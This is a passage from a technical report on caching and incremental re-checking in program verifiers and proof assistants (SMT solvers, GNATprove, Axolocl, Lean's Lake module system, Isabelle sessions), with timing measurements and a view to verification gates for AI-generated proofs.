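Bembenek and colleagues measured both methods in Formulog, a logic-programming language for writing program analyses. Formulog runs many threads and sends its queries in an order that programmers barely control. In 105 experiments, solving under assumptions beat a baseline that cleared all assertions between queries 79 times, while push and pop beat it only 39 times. Some gains were large. On one sorting program, the solver CVC4 reached the 30-minute limit both with the baseline and with push and pop, but finished in 30 seconds under assumptions. On a type checker that made about 90,000 queries,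 Z3 took 202 seconds under assumptions and 299 with push and pop. The baseline was still running after an hour.

On randomly generated graph problems that mixed integer arithmetic with arrays, however, the assumption method ran on average at about a third of the baseline's speed with CVC4 and a quarter with Yices, another solver. When Bembenek and colleagues changed the graph search so that consecutive queries shared long prefixes, at least one incremental method was faster than the baseline on 76 of 84 problems, and push and pop was faster than assumptions on 54. The order of queries therefore matters as much as the choice of solver. An agent's successive revisions share most of their formulas but may differ anywhere, which should favour assumptions. This is only a reasonable guess, because the experiments did not include successive revisions of one program.

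The assumption method also produced some avoidable "unknown" answers. In the type checker's largest run, it returned 546 unknowns, and 146 of them were resolved when the system reran the queries with push and pop. That is a small share of 90,000 queries, but a gate that solves under assumptions should retry an undecided query in another mode before it returns the verdict.

### The cost of incremental mode

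A solver usually simplifies a query before it starts to search, and many of these simplifications are safe only if no more formulas will be added. Suppose a variable x occurs only in the constraint x > y. The solver can always choose a large enough x, so it may delete the constraint. If the client then adds x < y, a solver that had deleted the first constraint would miss the contradiction, and a verifier would fail to prove a valid condition. A solver that accepts further formulas therefore has to restrict, undo or omit such simplifications. Z3's optimiser, for example, has an "incremental" option that disables preprocessing, according to the option's description in Libre-Chip's mirror of the Z3 source code.

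The Formulog results do not measure this slowdown, because the baseline also ran in incremental mode. Most of the evidence comes from users. Z3 switches to a different internal solver when it encounters a push. In 2018, a developer of KLEE, a symbolic execution tool, wrote in the LLVM mailing-list thread *Integrate with Z3 SMT solver* that this solver was slower. KLEE avoids push and pop.

Two questions on the programming site Stack Overflow show that incremental solving can be much faster or much slower than starting afresh for each query. Liu, in *what are the benefits of incremental solving*, reported that 500 related queries took 0.01 seconds incrementally and 16 seconds otherwise. Braione, in *z3 smt when should i prefer push pop to reset*, generally got the best results from pushing, but found a few cases in which resetting Z3 after every query was more than ten times faster. Both reports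 are old and concern particular workloads, so they don't show how large the effect is today.

Whoever runs a gate can find out which mode it uses by logging the commands that Boogie or Verus sends to Z3. A push in the log means that Z3 has left its one-shot mode. A sample of real queries is then worth timing in a fresh solver as well. Alternatively, Bembenek and colleagues suggest running different strategies at once and taking the first answer, though this uses extra processor time.

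Some workloads particularly suit a solver that keeps running between queries. In the Dafny prototype by Ciobâcă and colleagues, for example, the axioms could stay loaded while only the attempted proof step changes.

### Storing answers

Everything a solver has learned is lost when its process ends, but stored answers can be reused afterwards. Developers of symbolic execution tools stored answers early because these tools send solvers vast numbers of small, similar queries. KLEE, from 2008, caches results for sets of constraints and can reuse them even when a new query isn't an exact match. If x > 3 and x < 2 have no common solution, adding y = 0 cannot create one. If x = 5 solves x > 3 and x < 10, it also solves either constraint alone. Green, from 2012, rewrites constraints into a standard form before looking them up, so a > 3 in one program can match b > 3 in another. It stores the answers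 in a database for later runs.

Program verifiers mostly look for exact matches. Many rely on Why3, which sends verification conditions to several provers and records the results in a file called a session. Frama-C (2017), a framework for analysing C programs, could store and reuse proof results this way, according to a message on its mailing list. The most developed example is GNATprove, AdaCore's verifier for SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada.

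*GNATprove Tips and Tricks*, an older account by Moy, describes three levels of reuse. First, GNATprove compares file timestamps and attempts no new proofs for a source file if neither that file nor anything it depends on has changed. Otherwise, it regenerates the verification conditions, hashes each one, and calls a prover only for those whose hash does not match one it has already proved. Many conditions stay identical after an edit to a file because they depend on the program entities involved, not on whole files. Third, the session file keeps the results, and developers can share it through version control. At that time, GNATprove could not reuse a proof that was missing from the current session, such as one a colleague had just completed.

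AdaCore closed this gap in 2017. *Hash it and Cache it* (Kanig, 2017) explains that GNATprove translates a program into an intermediate file for Why3, then starts a separate process on that file, where it usually spends most of its time. The new feature first hashes the file together with all relevant parameters and looks for the hash on a server running memcached, a common caching program. If the server has a result, GNATprove skips the process. A whole team can use one server, so a developer who checks out code that a colleague has just verified gets the stored results.

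The shared cache is coarser than the hashes in Moy's account, because any edit that alters the intermediate file produces a new key for the whole file. But it keeps results for many versions at once, which suits an agent that abandons a change and returns to an earlier version. Memcached holds its entries in memory, so restarting the server empties the cache.

AdaCore's user guide, *How to Run GNATprove*, covers the shared cache alongside the older mechanisms. By default, GNATprove skips units (Ada's separately compiled parts) that have not changed. It also stores each proved check in the session, with the time and the number of reasoning steps the proof took. The "replay" option uses this record to rerun the proofs. For each check, it calls only the prover that succeeded last time, with slightly higher limits than that proof needed.

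Replay saves time because a normal run may try several provers before one succeeds. At proof level 3, GNATprove gives the solvers cvc5, Z3 and Alt-Ergo up to 20 seconds each. If they ran in that order and only Alt-Ergo succeeded, after 2 seconds, the check would take 42 seconds and its replay would take 2. Replay is slower than looking up a verdict, but it reruns a prover to confirm each result. A team could use the shared cache during the day and replay the session every night.

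When a gate uses replay and a prover named in the session is not installed, GNATprove issues a warning but still marks the check as proved. The gate should therefore have every prover available or treat warnings as errors. GNATprove also exits with a success code when some checks remain unproved, unless the user selects an option that turns them into errors. For results that repeat across machines, AdaCore recommends limiting reasoning steps instead of time, because a time limit makes the verdict depend on the machine's speed and load.

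GNATprove also restricts how a gate may split work across runs. AdaCore's *How to Use GNATprove in a Team* lists, among the assumptions behind a proof, the requirement that units that depend on one another in a cycle be analyzed in a single run. Otherwise the proof of unit A could rely on unit B while the proof of B relied on A, and GNATprove could not detect the circularity.

Other Why3 tools use similar keys. Why3's *Add a cache to the call of provers*, a proposal marked as work in progress, would store each prover's output under a checksum of the file sent to the prover, the prover's identity and its command-line options. Continuous integration could then use a cache committed with the code instead of running provers, and a nightly job would check that the cache was correct. The source code in OCaml's *package why3find*, a tool built on Why3, combines a checksum of each proof task with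 one for the prover. Including the prover matters because one solver may fail to prove a condition that another can.

### Storing what a proof used

A verdict stored under a hash can't be reused if the formula changes at all. Yet after a small edit the proof often needs the same facts as before, and finding those facts is much of the solver's work. A typical query from a program verifier contains thousands of axioms of the form "for all s, ...". The solver cannot try every possible s, so each axiom has a pattern called a trigger. Whenever a term matches the trigger, the solver adds the corresponding instance of the axiom. That instance may contain new terms that match other triggers, so the search can grow very quickly.

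When a solver proves a query unsatisfiable, it can also report an unsat core, a subset of the asserted facts that is itself contradictory. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (Tomb and Joshi, 2025) describes how Boogie obtains one. Boogie gives each labelled statement or contract clause its own Boolean variable, much like the activation literals above, and then asks the solver which labels the proof used. The core is not always minimal, so it may include facts the proof doesn't need.

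Tomb and Joshi use cores to find weak specifications. In one of their examples, a function is specified to return an index strictly between two others, but a caller passes two adjacent indices. No such index exists, so Dafny proves an obviously false assertion from the specification. The core reveals the problem because it does not include the assertion.

Cores can also support a verdict cache that remains usable after some edits. A new query that contains every fact in an old core must also be unsatisfiable. KLEE uses the same principle when it reuses the answer for a contradictory subset of constraints.

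More commonly, verifiers use a core to guide a new proof. F*, a programming language with an SMT-based verifier, can save the core of each successful query in a hint file. On the next run, it sends the solver only the saved facts, and if that fails, it sends the full query.

Gopinathan, Spiliopoulos and colleagues, in *Accelerating Automated Program Verifiers by Automatic Proof Localization*, presented at the CAV verification conference in 2025, found that a core alone is often not enough. Their small example has two axioms about sequences:

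1. Joining l and r gives a non-empty sequence exactly when l or r is non-empty.
2. A sequence s is non-empty exactly when its length is at least 1.

The program joins two non-empty sequences and asserts that the result is non-empty. Logically, the proof needs only axiom 1, so the core contains only that axiom. But suppose axiom 1's trigger requires the lengths of l and r to appear in the query. The assertion does not mention lengths, and they appeared in the original proof only because the solver had first applied axiom 2. Without axiom 2, the solver never applies axiom 1, and the proof fails. Gopinathan and colleagues call axiom 2 a lurking axiom. Their tool, Axolocl, finds such axioms by reading Z3's log of the original proof and tracing each axiom in the core back through the instances that led to it.

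Axolocl then rewrites the Boogie program so that each assertion has access only to its own list of axioms. It puts each axiom behind an extra trigger, which works as a switch. An assertion P that needs axioms 1 and 2 becomes, in outline:

```
if (*) {                  // Boogie verifies both branches
    assume ax1(true);     // make axiom 1 available
    assume ax2(true);     // make axiom 2 available
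    assert P;
    assume false;         // nothing left to prove on this branch
}
assume P;                 // justified by the branch above
```

The star stands for an arbitrary choice, so Boogie has to verify both branches. The first proves P with the two axioms. The second assumes P and continues without them, so the axioms used for P do not slow down later proofs. An outdated list of axioms cannot make a wrong program pass, because removing axioms never lets the solver prove more. At worst, the proof fails and the verifier has to try again with all the axioms.

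Gopinathan and colleagues tested Axolocl on 365 Boogie files from eight projects, leaving out files that took two seconds or less to verify. They averaged 50 runs of each file, with a limit of ten minutes per run. For files that took longer than a minute, they report speed-ups of up to 100 to 1,000 times and no slowdowns. One file that originally took about 35 seconds became four times slower. The totals for whole projects changed far less:

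| Project | Before (s) | After (s) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viper test suite | 3,070 | 711 | 4.3 |
| Komodo, a secure-enclave monitor | 45 | 15 | 3.0 |
| Cedar, an authorisation language | 967 | 349 | 2.8 |
| Daisy-NFSD, a file system | 69 | 50 | 1.4 |
| EVM disassembler | 141 | 131 | 1.1 |
| VeriBetrKV, a key-value store | 6,569 | 5,757 | 1.1 |
| Dafny-VMC, a statistics library | 2 | 2 | 1.0 |
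| AWS cryptographic library | 370 | 380 | 1.0 |

Total time for the eight projects fell from 11,233 seconds to 7,395, a speedup of about 1.5 times. The AWS library got no faster, which is discouraging for gates because it was the only one of these projects under active maintenance with verification in continuous integration. Gopinathan and colleagues suspect that its developers had already tuned the slow proofs by hand. Axolocl still cut the library's axiom instances by a factor of 3.2, so a smaller search does not always take less time. Code newly written by an AI agent will not have had hand tuning and may gain more, though the study did not test this.

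The lists had to be precise. In a separate comparison on the Viper files, lists for individual assertions gave a speed-up of 4.8, but one combined list per procedure made verification slower than it was originally.

Gopinathan and colleagues renamed symbols and reordered assertions at random to test whether the speed-ups would persist after edits. The slowest files kept their large speed-ups, but the average speed-up across all files fell. These changes substituted for real revisions, which the study did not have. An edit that requires a new fact is harder to handle because the old list does not include that fact. Proof localisation also needs one successful proof to start from, so it cannot help an agent that is still looking for its first proof of an assertion.

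### What survives a restart, a move or an edit

| What is kept | After a restart | On another machine | After a small change to the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live solver state | Lost | Lost | Still usable for the unchanged formulas |
| Stored verdicts | Usable if on disk or on a running server | Usable through a shared session or cache | Lost for that query |
| Facts used by a past proof | Usable if saved | Usable if the file travels with the code | Usually usable, but the solver has to run |

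The entries for stored verdicts depend on the tool. KeY, a verifier for Java, can reuse parts of proofs that are open at the same time. According to KeY's *Proof Caching*, it does not yet save this information between runs, so a gate that restarts KeY for every revision would not benefit from the cache.

Live state, by contrast, remains usable after edits, but only if the same process handles each successive revision. This is practical for an agent working on its own machine but harder for a gate that distributes revisions among many machines, because each revision would have to go to the machine that checked the previous one.

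In T = S + aF, stored verdicts reduce a, the share of checking that an edit affects. Live state and recorded facts reduce the time that the affected checks take, so they can still help when an edit changes nearly every formula and the cache has no verdicts to reuse. If the hypothetical project with 600 seconds of checking sped up by a factor of 1.5, as Gopinathan and colleagues' eight projects did together, its worst-case wait would fall from 620 seconds to about 415. Queries that time out after trivial edits would still make this estimate unreliable.

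## Build caching in Lean

In a proof assistant such as Lean, most of the proof search happens during elaboration, so that is the work a cache has to save. Ullrich, in *Scaling Lean to the next Millions of Lines of Proofs*, a talk from 2023, broke down the time Lean took to build the whole of Mathlib. Type class inference, the search for facts such as "the real numbers form a ring", took 45 per cent of the time. The simplifier and other tactics took another 27 per cent, and the kernel only 4 per cent. (Ullrich works at the Lean FRO, the nonprofit organisation that develops Lean.)

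Lean reuses earlier work at the level of the file, the declaration and the tactic, which is a single step in a proof (Ullrich, 2026, *A deep dive into Lean's processing pipeline*). Suppose an AI model changes one tactic in a Mathlib file that thousands of other files import, directly or indirectly. Lean can keep the earlier steps of that proof and all the declarations above it. Lake, Lean's build tool, then has to work out which other files need checking again.

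### Reuse inside a file

While a file is open in an editor, Lean saves snapshots of its state as it processes the file from top to bottom. After an edit, it continues from the last snapshot before the change. Ullrich describes the method as purely syntactic, because Lean reuses only the parser and elaborator results above the edit, without checking whether anything below it depends on what changed.

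An edit near the top of a file therefore makes Lean recheck most of the file. If a file contains 100 theorems that each take a second to check, changing the 95th means redoing 6 seconds of work, while changing the 5th means redoing 96, even if no other theorem uses it. Boogie's method-level cache would recheck only the method that changed.

Parallelism can shorten this wait. Later declarations need only a theorem's statement, not its proof, so Lean can elaborate many proofs at once and run the kernel alongside them. On eight processors, the 96 seconds could fall to 12 at best. The command line reports results in file order, but the language server, which editors use, can report them in any order. An agent connected to the language server may therefore receive the error in its edited proof before the rest of the file has finished.

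The same rule applies within a proof. If the fourth of ten tactics takes 20 seconds, Lean reruns it after an edit to the third tactic but not after an edit to the eighth. Some tactics run other tactics inside them, for example to prove several cases separately. Lean reruns everything inside such a tactic unless it explicitly supports incremental execution. Pressing return after a tactic also used to make Lean rerun that tactic and lose its progress on everything after it, until a release described in The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) fixed the problem in August.

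All these snapshots are in the memory of a running process, so a new command-line build can't use them. In April 2026 Ullrich listed saving them to disk as work in progress, and the server and Lake sections of the August release notes do not list it as finished. For a gate that runs Lake from the command line, the smallest unit of reuse is still a whole file, so changing one tactic means re-elaborating every theorem in that file. An agent can shorten its wait by moving slow, finished lemmas into a separate file and importing that file into the one it is still editing.

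### Compiled files and stale files

When Lean finishes a file, it saves the result in a compiled .olean file, which holds the definitions and theorems along with tables that tactics use, such as the table of lemmas available to the simplifier. Another file can then import the result without rerunning the commands that produced it.

Lean 4 maps .olean files directly into memory, so it doesn't have to decode them first. In Ullrich's measurements from 2023, this cut the time to import Mathlib from 10.6 seconds in Lean 3 to 1.5, although the files took up 3.1 GB on disk instead of 436 MB. Import time also depends heavily on the setup, and Che and colleagues measured 13.5 seconds on their cluster.

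The Lean Language Reference's *Lake* describes how Lake decides whether a compiled file is stale. Lake reads the import lines of each source file to find its dependencies. Beside each build product, it keeps a trace file with a combined hash of the inputs. Lake reruns Lean and saves a new trace only if the inputs' hashes have changed.

The trace also stores the messages from the original build, and Lake replays them whenever it reuses the result. Lean accepts an unfinished proof with only a warning, but the option `--wfail` makes any warning fail the build. A gate that uses this option therefore rejects an unfinished proof even when Lake reuses the result without rechecking the file.

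Another option, `--old`, is unsuitable for a gate. It rebuilds modified files but skips the files that import them, so a proof that no longer works could keep its old verdict. A safer option is `--no-build`, which builds nothing and exits with an error if anything is out of date.

In 2023 Lake had no early cutoff, which Ullrich calls "short-circuiting". Its behaviour amounted to giving each file f the key

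key(f) = hash(source(f), key(g) for every g that f imports)

Correcting one proof near the bottom of Mathlib's import hierarchy therefore changed the key of every file that imported it, directly or indirectly, and could force Lake to rebuild nearly the whole library.

By April 2026 a full build covered more than 9,000 files. Ullrich reports that it took 9 minutes 30 seconds on an AMD EPYC 9455 server processor at 2,300 per cent processor use, which means that 23 threads were busy on average. The build therefore used about 3.6 processor-hours, or a little under 1.5 processor-seconds per file. It would take at least 55 minutes on a machine with four threads of the same speed.

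### Public and private data

Lean's module system adds the missing early cutoff. A source file opts in by starting with the keyword `module`. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Source Files and Modules*, Lean then separates what the file offers to others, its public scope, from what only the file itself can use. It writes them to separate .olean files, with a third for documentation and source positions, which only the language server needs. Early cutoff changes the key, in outline, to

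key(f) = hash(source(f), public(g) for every g whose public data f can see)

so editing g affects f only if g's public data changes. A file that uses another's private data, which the module system allows in some cases, depends on that data too.

Declarations are private unless their author marks them public. Making a definition public reveals its name and type but not its body, unless the author also adds `@[expose]`. Proofs are always private. Lean can hide them because its logic treats any two proofs of the same statement as interchangeable, so a later theorem cannot depend on which proof an earlier one has. A theorem's statement plays the same role as a method's contract in Dafny.

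The manual's small example is a public function, `incr`, that adds 1 to a number recursively. It returns 1 for 0, and for any larger number it calls itself on the previous number and adds 1 to the result. A public theorem in the same file states that `incr` does the same as adding 1 directly.

Inside this file, the proof can unfold `incr` into its two cases. Other files can call `incr` and use the theorem, but they cannot unfold the function. Its author could later redefine `incr n` as `n + 1`, repair the theorem's proof if necessary, and leave the proofs in other files untouched. If the body were exposed, a proof in another file might depend on unfolding it, so the change would be public. Dafny distinguishes opaque functions from ordinary ones in the same way.

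The way one file imports another also affects how much Lake rebuilds after a change. Suppose B imports A, and C imports B. With a plain `import`, A's public data enters only B's private scope. When that data changes, Lake rebuilds B but can skip C if B's own public data is unchanged. With `public import`, B passes A's public data on to C, so Lake rebuilds both when that data changes. B can use a plain import for a theorem it needs only inside a proof, but it needs a public import for anything its public statements mention.

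A file can use `import all` to access the private data of another file in the same package, and it then depends on that data as well. The manual suggests this for a library that keeps its definitions in one file and the basic lemmas about them in another.

Early cutoff is safe only if the separation it depends on is correct. The August 2026 release fixed a soundness bug in the module system, which is one reason to have an independent checker examine compiled files before relying on them.

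### Three edits to one file

Mathlib moved to the module system on 19 November 2025 (Morrison 2025, *Mathlib has moved to the new module system*). To keep existing proofs working, the conversion put nearly everything into sections marked `@[expose] public`. Most of Mathlib's definitions are therefore exposed and most of its theorems are public, so proofs are the main part of a file that other files do not depend on.

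Two weeks before the switch, for example, Ullrich tested the converted library by editing Data/Real/Basic.lean, a file about the real numbers. He added a comment, a line of documentation and an extra step in a proof. He posted the result in Morrison's *moving to the module system* (2025), a thread on the Lean community's chat. Lake rebuilt only that file, in 1.8 seconds, and the whole command took 3.7 seconds. Lake presumably spent most of the remaining time confirming that the rest of the 7,479 build jobs required no work.

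Changing a proof can still alter public data in one case. If a theorem's entire proof is `rfl`, meaning that both sides are equal by definition, Lean records that fact for tactics in other files to use. Writing `by rfl` instead proves the same theorem without recording the fact. Ullrich regards the choice as part of the file's interface, so switching between them is a public change.

Suppose instead that the model adds a public theorem to the file. Morrison confirms that Lake rebuilds everything downstream, even though no existing proof uses the new theorem. Another participant in the thread suggested that this is because a proof may contain a step such as `try exact my_theorem`, which uses a theorem of that name if one exists and otherwise does nothing. Adding the theorem changes what that step does. A cache that recorded only the facts a proof had used would miss this change, because the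 proof depended on the theorem's absence.

If half of Mathlib's files were downstream of the new theorem and took the average time to build, the rebuild would take nearly 5 minutes on Ullrich's machine and at least 27 minutes on four threads. Agents add lemmas constantly, so it matters where they put them. A private lemma affects only files that use `import all`, and a public lemma in a new file affects nothing until another file imports it.

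The same file defines `IsPowMul`, the property that f(aⁿ) = f(a)ⁿ for every n ≥ 1. If the model rewrites this exposed definition, Lake again rebuilds everything downstream, even if the new wording means the same as the old, because Lake compares hashes. Che and colleagues' gate would at least use Lean's kernel to check whether the two versions are equal.

Narrower interfaces would stop some of these rebuilds. Lean builds the real numbers from Cauchy sequences of fractions, but few theorems about real numbers depend on this. Morrison expects that changing the definitions about Cauchy sequences will eventually require rebuilding only as far as the construction of the real numbers. Mathlib's maintainers first have to hide many definitions and replace public imports with plain ones. Hiding a definition breaks any proof elsewhere that unfolds it, so each such proof needs a theorem to use instead.

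*Lean 4.27.0-rc1* (The Lean Language Reference, December 2025) describes new options for shake, a program that finds unnecessary imports. In an early trial on a file about spheres, Ullrich's version of shake proposed replacing one public import with a more basic one and four plain imports.

### How much time early cutoff saves

Morrison's announcement includes a recording in which Mathlib rebuilds instantly after a change to a proof. Ullrich measured 3.7 seconds for a similar edit. In the discussion after the switch, he also reported that rebuilding Mathlib took 1.2 seconds after he removed a linter setting and 13 seconds after he edited a file on Fourier analysis. Each time Lake rebuilt only the edited file, so the wait depended on how long that file took to build.

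These demonstrations use chosen edits, and nobody appears to have published the distribution of rebuild times over ordinary changes to Mathlib. Ullrich (2024), in *Are We Fast Yet*, tentatively suggested measuring incremental builds as an average over recent commits. At the time, the regular benchmarks he described covered full builds, individual files and operations such as importing Mathlib.

A short typical wait is weak evidence of a short average wait unless we know how often slow rebuilds occur. If a proof edit takes 3.7 seconds to recheck and a full rebuild takes 570, full rebuilds account for half of the total waiting time when about 1 edit in 155 triggers one. Agents that often add public lemmas or change definitions low in the library could easily exceed that rate.

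Ullrich also reports that 64 per cent of Mathlib's stored data is private. The share of edits that touch only private data could be much higher or lower, because a large proof may never change while a short definition may go through many versions.

The module system has reduced memory use more than full-build time. Importing Mathlib now takes 48 per cent less memory, a saving of 2.8 GB. In the benchmarks before the switch, full-build time fell by only 0.5 per cent and processor instructions rose by 2 per cent. In T = S + aF, early cutoff lowers a but leaves F almost unchanged.

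For many AI provers, a is already small for a different reason. Their proofs usually sit in a project that imports Mathlib without changing it, often in a file that no other file imports. In that case, early cutoff saves nothing. The wait is the time spent loading Mathlib and elaborating that one file, so keeping Mathlib loaded on a server helps more.

### Unexpected rebuilds

While testing the conversion, Morrison found that replacing a proof step with a placeholder gave a fast rebuild, but replacing it with a different correct step rebuilt everything downstream. This happened because a tactic had created private helper declarations, and an option meant to ease the conversion had exported them. The Lean developers fixed this before Mathlib switched.

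Tactics and macros also cause rebuilds because they are programs that run while Lean elaborates other files, so a change to one may change the results in every file that uses it. Lake must track the functions a program calls as well as the program's own text, because the compiler may have combined their code with the program's. Files import such programs with `meta import`, and Lake rebuilds the importing files whenever the compiled code changes, even if no type or statement has. The manual recommends keeping ordinary helper functions in separate files, so that fewer files depend on compiled code.

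The compiler can also affect other files. Ullrich notes that it produces public data that changes more readily than the rest, although only programs that run during elaboration need this data. In April 2026 the developers were moving compilation into a separate build step, for which The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.0-rc1* (2026) had listed preparatory work in February. Until the move is finished, an edit that changes no type or statement can still change a file's public data.

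A project's settings can also cause a lot of unwanted work. Olšák (2026), in *Unwanted Mathlib recompilation after adding as a dependency*, created a new project, imported Mathlib and found that a build had about 16,000 jobs instead of 8,000. The template for new projects had included an executable, and because it imported Mathlib, Lake began compiling all of Mathlib into machine code. The remedy was to stop the executable from importing Mathlib or to delete it, since a gate that only checks proofs doesn't need one.

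Upgrading Lean requires rebuilding everything, because compiled files from one version do not work with another. If an agent changes the Lean version during a repair, even a small revision needs a full build unless someone has already published compiled files for the new version.

Projects outside Mathlib get early cutoff only if they too adopt the module system, which stopped being experimental in December 2025 but remains optional. A file that hasn't opted in loads the private data of everything it imports, so a changed proof still counts as a changed input. Files that have opted in can't import such a file. In Himmel's thread *Sebastian Ullrich* (2026), about a talk on the module system, Jireh Loreaux warned that one important library that hasn't opted in could therefore force every project that uses it to give up the module system.

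Sullivan (2026), in *Lean 4.27 Module System*, calls converting about 1,500 existing files to the module system "rather painful". He recommends making every import public and exposing every definition. A project converted this way can reuse results after a proof changes, but gains little when a definition changes.

### Sharing compiled files between machines

Almost all Mathlib users download it already compiled rather than building it themselves. The command `lake exe cache get` fetches the compiled files from Mathlib's own cache, which continuous integration fills. In January 2024 Ullrich put the download at 200 MB, compressed from 3.1 GB. The module system has made the main .olean files 60 per cent smaller, but with the private data and the language server data included, the total is slightly larger than before. As of April 2026, downloading only the parts a user needs was still on the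 developers' to-do list.

Mathlib's cache tracks changes more coarsely than Lake's traces do. Nawrocki (2023), in *Coarseness of Mathlib.Cache*, found that every file's hash also covered the project's configuration, dependency list and Lean version. When he changed the version of a documentation tool, he could no longer use any cache entry, although no proof depended on that tool. Lake's traces stayed the same for files that did not use the tool.

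Shared caches also explain the problem that took longest to resolve after Mathlib's switch. Michael Rothgang reported that adding a harmless linter setting to a lemma set off a large rebuild, but Ullrich could not reproduce it. Two weeks later Rothgang found that his computer rebuilt almost nothing after such an edit, while continuous integration rebuilt a lot. His computer still had the previous revision's compiled files, so Lake could check that their public data had not changed. Continuous integration looked in the shared cache for files matching the new revision and found none for the edited file or the files that depend on it, so it had no earlier versions to compare against.

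Ullrich suggested having continuous integration download the compiled files for the commit before the push, so that Lake can apply early cutoff as it does on a developer's computer. Bryan Gin-ge Chen prepared such a change in December 2025. It may not help when someone pushes several times in quick succession, because the earlier commit may not have finished building. An AI agent that submits revisions every few minutes would often have this problem. Its gate would do better to start from the newest revision it has fully built.

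Lake's newer cache should remove the need for this workaround. It can store individual build products locally and exchange them with a remote server, and each version of Lean has its own store. The Lean Language Reference introduced the local cache as a way to share compiled files between separate copies of the same repository, which suits a group of agents that each work in their own copy. The manual's chapter on Lake describes the local and remote caches as experimental, and users have to switch the local one on.

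In April 2026 Ullrich reported that the developers were extending this cache to find a match even when some indirect inputs differ. If only a proof has changed in a file near the bottom of Mathlib, the compiled files that depend on it should then be available for download under the new revision too. The August release included part of this work. Lake packs a module's build products into an archive, and identical products now give identical archives, regardless of the inputs or machine used to build them. If an agent edits a comment in an imported file, continuous integration has no new archives to upload for the files that depend on it, and the server can keep one copy for both revisions.

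## Build caching and proof selection in Isabelle and Rocq

Isabelle reuses results in larger units than Lean does. It groups related source files, called theories, into a session, checks them together and saves the prover's state in a file called a heap image. The *Theory Sessions* chapter of Isabelle's system manual compares this image to a compiler's object code. Each session has one parent. Isabelle loads the parent's image and continues from there, so it doesn't check the parent's theories again. Most sessions descend from HOL, the basic library for higher-order logic.

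Loading an image takes far less time than repeating the proofs used to build it. Huch and Wenzel (2024), in *Distributed Parallel Build for the Isabelle Archive of Formal Proofs*, report that HOL takes about 155 seconds to build. Its image occupies 200 MiB, or 50 MiB compressed, and unpacks in 0.3 seconds on a fast machine.

### When Isabelle reruns a session

After each run, Isabelle stores a small record of what went in and what came out. Makarius Wenzel, in *Pure/Thy/store.scala*, a file of Isabelle's source code, defines it as hashes of the session's sources, of the heap images it started from and of the image it produced, together with a code for success or failure. In outline, the cache key is

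key(s) = (hash(sources used by s), hash(parent image of s))

Isabelle reruns a session if either part has changed, if the last run failed, or if an image that another session needs is missing.

If an AI model corrects one proof in HOL, the HOL image almost certainly changes, even though every statement in HOL stays the same, because the image is a snapshot of the whole prover process. The sessions directly above HOL then have a different input, and rebuilding them changes the input of the sessions above them. Isabelle could stop early only if a rebuilt image were identical to the old one. In Lean's module system, proofs are private, so the same correction would not require other files to be rebuilt.

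Most edits require less rechecking than this. Huch and Wenzel observe that in the Archive of Formal Proofs (AFP), the main collection of Isabelle developments, a few sessions are used heavily by other sessions and many are not used at all. An edit to a session without dependents requires rebuilding only that session, although that still means rechecking all its theories.

An Isabelle session can't have two parents. In a mailing-list thread that Fernandez opened, the advice for merging two sessions was to choose one as the parent and reload the other's theories from source. Isabelle therefore checks some theories in large developments several times. Huch and Wenzel estimate that removing this repetition would make AFP builds at most 1.75 times faster. One option they consider is to skip the proofs of theories from another session. A gate could allow this if it also required the other session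 to pass.

Some of Isabelle's build options suit a gate better than others. With `-n`, Isabelle builds nothing and returns the status of the selected sessions, so a gate can check with little computation whether the stored results are current. With `-f`, it builds everything afresh. The "soft build" option, `-S`, selects only sessions whose sources have changed and ignores the state of the images, so a session could keep its old verdict after its parent changed.

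Heap images can also be copied between machines. *The remote_build Tool* (Sternagel, 2018) describes an add-on that built images on a powerful remote machine and copied them back. The images had to be copied carefully, or Isabelle would start a new build. The standard `isabelle sync` command can now upload images, and a later build on the receiving machine checks them and replaces any that are out of date. Both machines need the same platform for ML, the language in which the prover runs.

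### Smaller steps in the editor

Isabelle's editor works with single commands, such as a definition, a lemma or a step in a proof. Like Lean's, it reruns only what comes after an edit, including the commands in open theories that import the edited theory. An agent connected to this interface can learn of an error in its proof without waiting for a session to finish.

The editor also starts from a heap image, and the choice of image affects the wait. According to a reply to Chou on the Isabelle mailing list, the editor reloads any theory outside its starting image, even if another image contains it. Users can name a different image when they start the editor, or have it build one containing everything the edited session requires.

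The batch build does run individual proofs in parallel. *READ-EVAL-PRINT in Parallel and Asynchronous Proof-checking* explains how the 2013 paper's batch mode starts each proof as a separate task and waits for all of them at the end of the session. This works because, as in Lean, other proofs need only the theorem's statement. This separation could also support a cache of individual proofs, but Isabelle's batch build stores its result only for the whole session.

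### Building the Archive of Formal Proofs

In June 2024 the Archive of Formal Proofs had about 830 entries and 4.4 million lines. Anyone who changes Isabelle or its basic libraries has to repair every entry that the change breaks, often after several attempts. The people who do this work consider 45 minutes the longest tolerable wait while doing something else. Build time on one large server had grown to between four and eight hours.

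Huch and Wenzel spread the build over several machines. They keep heap images in a shared database, from which each machine fetches those it needs. Isabelle can start whichever session is ready, or it can plan a schedule from the recorded times of earlier builds. The planned schedule runs short sessions on one thread, gives long ones up to eight, and reserves the fastest machines for the longest chains of dependent sessions. Starting without records, it needed seven or eight builds before its estimates were close. On eight desktop-class machines, the results were:

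| What was built | Default: elapsed | Planned: elapsed | Default: processor hours | Planned: processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isabelle's own sessions | 8 min 10 s | 9 min 12 s | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| AFP without slow sessions | 42 min 16 s | 35 min 40 s | 37.4 | 65.0 |
| AFP with slow sessions | 49 min 9 s | 40 min 50 s | 45.9 | 73.8 |
| AFP with very slow sessions | 2 h 7 min | 1 h 59 min | 50.9 | 77.0 |

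Huch and Wenzel report a speed-up of more than 100, but that figure is processor time divided by elapsed time, and the extra parallelism raised the processor time. For the AFP without slow sessions, the planned schedule finished 16 per cent sooner than the default but used 74 per cent more processor time. The build takes under 45 minutes, compared with the four to eight hours people used to wait, so the wait is roughly 7 to 13 times shorter. The very slow sessions add little work but more than an hour of waiting, because extra machines can't shorten a single long session much.

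All this shortens F, the time for checking everything, but does not change the unit of reuse. It also makes the queue more important. *Isabelle as Systems Platform* (Huch 2024) describes the server that now manages these builds. Users can submit unpublished changes to Isabelle and the AFP together, which the previous system did not allow. The server runs one cluster build at a time, alongside any number of single-machine builds. If ten agents each submitted a change that needed the 36-minute build, the last would wait about six hours for its verdict.

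The proofs about the seL4 operating-system kernel are another large Isabelle project and follow the same session rules. Nobody appears to have published comparably recent and complete build times for them.

### Rocq's compiled files and interfaces

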